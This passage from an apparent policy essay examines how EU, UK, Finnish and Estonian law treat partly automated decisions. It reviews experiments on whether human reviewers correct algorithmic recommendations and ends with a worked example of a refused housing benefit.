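The judgment gives no percentage for "draws strongly", and it is unclear whether it covers an authority that calculates its own scores. The argument about the gap depends on three parties being involved, and a benefits agency that runs its own model can explain the score itself. But the broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of parties, and the applicant has as much at stake either way. A court guided by the purpose of Article 22 would probably extend the judgment to such an agency, though the text doesn't require it.

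The result of the test also does not depend on the quality of the score, so a bank that follows an excellent score in 98% of cases is in the same position as one that blindly follows a bad score.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new rules don't apply to decisions taken before that date.

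Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). A decision-maker can therefore no longer credibly argue that a signature alone is enough. The article does not specify how much time, competence or authority the person involved needs.

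Once a decision counts as solely automated, the new rules are looser than the old ones. An organisation used to need a contract, a legal authorisation or explicit consent. Now it needs none of these unless one of two restrictions applies:

- If the decision uses sensitive data, the person must have given explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest with a basis in law.
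- The organisation may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for using personal data that covers purposes such as preventing crime.

In return, for every significant automated decision based on personal data, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Ministers can also make deeming regulations, under which there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement in particular cases. A minister could use this power to rule out a two-second approval, or to accept a batch check of 500 files as meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

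The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore falls outside that rule if an officer could have rejected it, even if she never rejects any.

According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles and encourage innovation while keeping robust safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". EDRi's objection to a similar change in the EU's Article 22 also applies here. Under a ban, an organisation has to find a legal ground before it switches the system on, but the British rules let it start straight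 away, and much then depends on whether people notice and contest wrong decisions.

The government's position still has some merit. A ban on full automation gives organisations a strong incentive to hire someone to click "approve". If full automation is lawful with safeguards, an organisation can admit that it automates the decision, and the person affected gets notice and a right to a real reviewer. Some incentive remains because the four safeguards cost money, but it is weaker.

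The result will depend mostly on how strictly the regulator interprets "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, says review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and "more than a token gesture".

### The EU proposal leaves "solely" alone

The European Commission's proposal to turn Article 22 into a permission with conditions has gained little support from governments. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that the member states' first compromise text dropped the change. Later drafts, such as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, kept the prohibition.

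Eleven business federations, including those of Germany, France and Italy, protested in June. In SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026), they backed the Commission's version, which would replace the right with three explicit legal bases. They argued that the change would suit modern services and the AI Act better, and they wanted the article's existing safeguards to stay unchanged.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the Council adopted in October, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany had wanted an impact assessment first. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February.

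This dispute has less effect on partly automated decisions than one might expect, because both the Commission's wording and the May draft keep the word "solely". Whichever side prevails, courts will still have to work out how much a human must do, with the SCHUFA judgment as their main guide.

### Do people correct the machine?

All these tests assume that a person who is really involved protects the applicant. Experiments give that assumption only partial support.

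In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025) tested for the European Commission's research centre whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. They had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions using AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated and others from a system programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

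The result is not very surprising, because discrimination shows up when somebody compares hundreds of files, and an overseer normally sees one at a time. The finding is strong evidence against relying on the person who signs to catch bias, but weaker evidence about whether that person would catch factual mistakes in a single file.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,784 people checking AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged, which made flagging more work. Those sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. The participants were not officials, and their answers did not affect anyone's benefits. But in many offices, too, officials can agree with the program in one click but must write a justification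 to disagree.

Earlier evidence from public administration is mixed:

- Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in childcare benefits had just made them wary.
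- De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a real fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A glitch had produced wrong risk scores for some reports of child neglect and abuse. The staff who took the calls were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.
- In Poland, job centres used a program from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile. According to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation published, they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

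The Dutch experiments compare two kinds of advice. They don't show whether officials would have spotted bad advice of either kind, though they are sometimes taken as good news. The American study comes closest to showing that a human decision-maker protects the person affected. Its workers could check the score against the caller's account and the county's records, whereas a Polish clerk had little time and mainly the answers that the program had already used.

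A required human can help when she has information the machine lacks and the freedom to act on it. If she has neither, her signature mostly shifts blame to her. Green (2022) was harsher in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After reviewing 41 such policies, he argued that people cannot perform the oversight they require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that the planned oversight works before adopting a system.

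A person can also make the result worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance. Models have improved a lot since those experiments, so this problem has probably grown. But an applicant may want somebody to hear her out as well as an accurate decision, and experiments on error rates don't measure that.

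### Laws that put a person back

Two recent laws require human involvement in decisions, while many legislatures have been removing it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

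The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. These duties apply whether or not an official signs, so they are wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act also requires the organisation to tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them.

The duties are narrower in another respect, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple averaging, would probably have escaped them. Finland's law allows full automation only with rules that people have written. A Finnish agency that follows this law will therefore rarely come under the AI Act when it fully automates decisions, but it will when a learning model drafts decisions for officials to sign.

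Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it sets no minimum time per file and no standard for how many errors they should catch. An agency could therefore comply and still get the results that Gaudeul and colleagues found.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the two institutions agreed a new timeline in May, after failing to in April. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

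In November 2026, five months after allowing agencies to automate decisions, Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a Platform Work Act by 51 votes to 22. The act applies to private companies and covers couriers and drivers who find work through apps such as Bolt and Wolt. About 55,000 people find work this way each week. According to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

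If an automated system "supports or triggers" a restriction, a refusal to pay or a change in contractual status, the platform must explain the decision in writing. The worker can request a human review, and if the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it or pay compensation within 14 days.

The words "supports or triggers" matter more than the requirement that a human decide. An employee who closes accounts all day on a program's recommendation may satisfy that requirement. The worker whose account is closed still gets an explanation and a review, because those rights don't depend on proving that no human looked at the case.

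Estonia's Act implements a 2024 EU directive, and ERR News reports that it does only the minimum required after lobbying by the platforms. Trade unions had wanted stronger collective rights. Unlike the other laws, the directive also bars platforms from dismissing or punishing the people who oversee their systems for doing that work, including for overriding a decision. Norway's ferry contract creates the opposite incentive by penalising the company when captains take the controls too often.

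### A refused housing benefit

Anna applies for a housing benefit of €480 a month. The agency's learning model scores how likely each applicant is to be hiding a partner, and recommends refusal for scores above 70. Her brother has his post sent to her flat, so she scores 82. An official handles 60 files in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes each. Across the agency, officials follow 97% of recommended refusals. The table shows Anna's rights under each rule, depending on what the official does with her file.

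| Rule | The official clicks "approve" | The official asks Anna about the address and weighs her answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, as the 2018 guidelines read it | Solely automated, so unlawful unless a statute authorises it with safeguards | Outside the article |
| SCHUFA judgment | The score may itself be the decision | The same, because the test concerns the agency's general practice |
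| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Lawful without special authorisation unless it uses sensitive data; Anna has the four safeguards | Outside these articles |
| Finland's 2023 rules | Automated, and unlawful because nobody wrote the model's rules | Lawful as a partly automated decision |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk; the agency must provide competent oversight and tell Anna about the system | The same |

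The SCHUFA test helps Anna even if her own official was careful, because she does not have to prove what happened during those seven minutes. Under the other tests for automation she does, and her letter carries an official's name. She could ask the agency for the logic behind the score, but the GDPR expressly grants a right to that information only for automated decisions. She therefore needs the information to find out whether she is entitled to it. A data protection authority or a court can resolve this by inspecting the agency's logs.

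The logs would show how long the file was open and how often officials disagree with the model, but these measures are not enough to tell whether the officials protect anyone from wrongful refusals. The agency's officials overturn 30 of 1,000 recommended refusals, so they agree with the model 97% of the time. If the model was wrong in exactly those 30 cases, they corrected every mistake, but if it was wrong in 150, at least 120 people lost a benefit they were entitled to.

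An agency could find out which it is by secretly adding files whose correct outcome it already knows to its officials' work, some with a wrong recommendation attached, and counting how many of the wrong recommendations they catch. The agency would also learn whether seven minutes is enough, and whether officials ever ask an applicant to say whose post comes to her flat. Neither the British Act nor Article 14 of the AI Act requires such a test.
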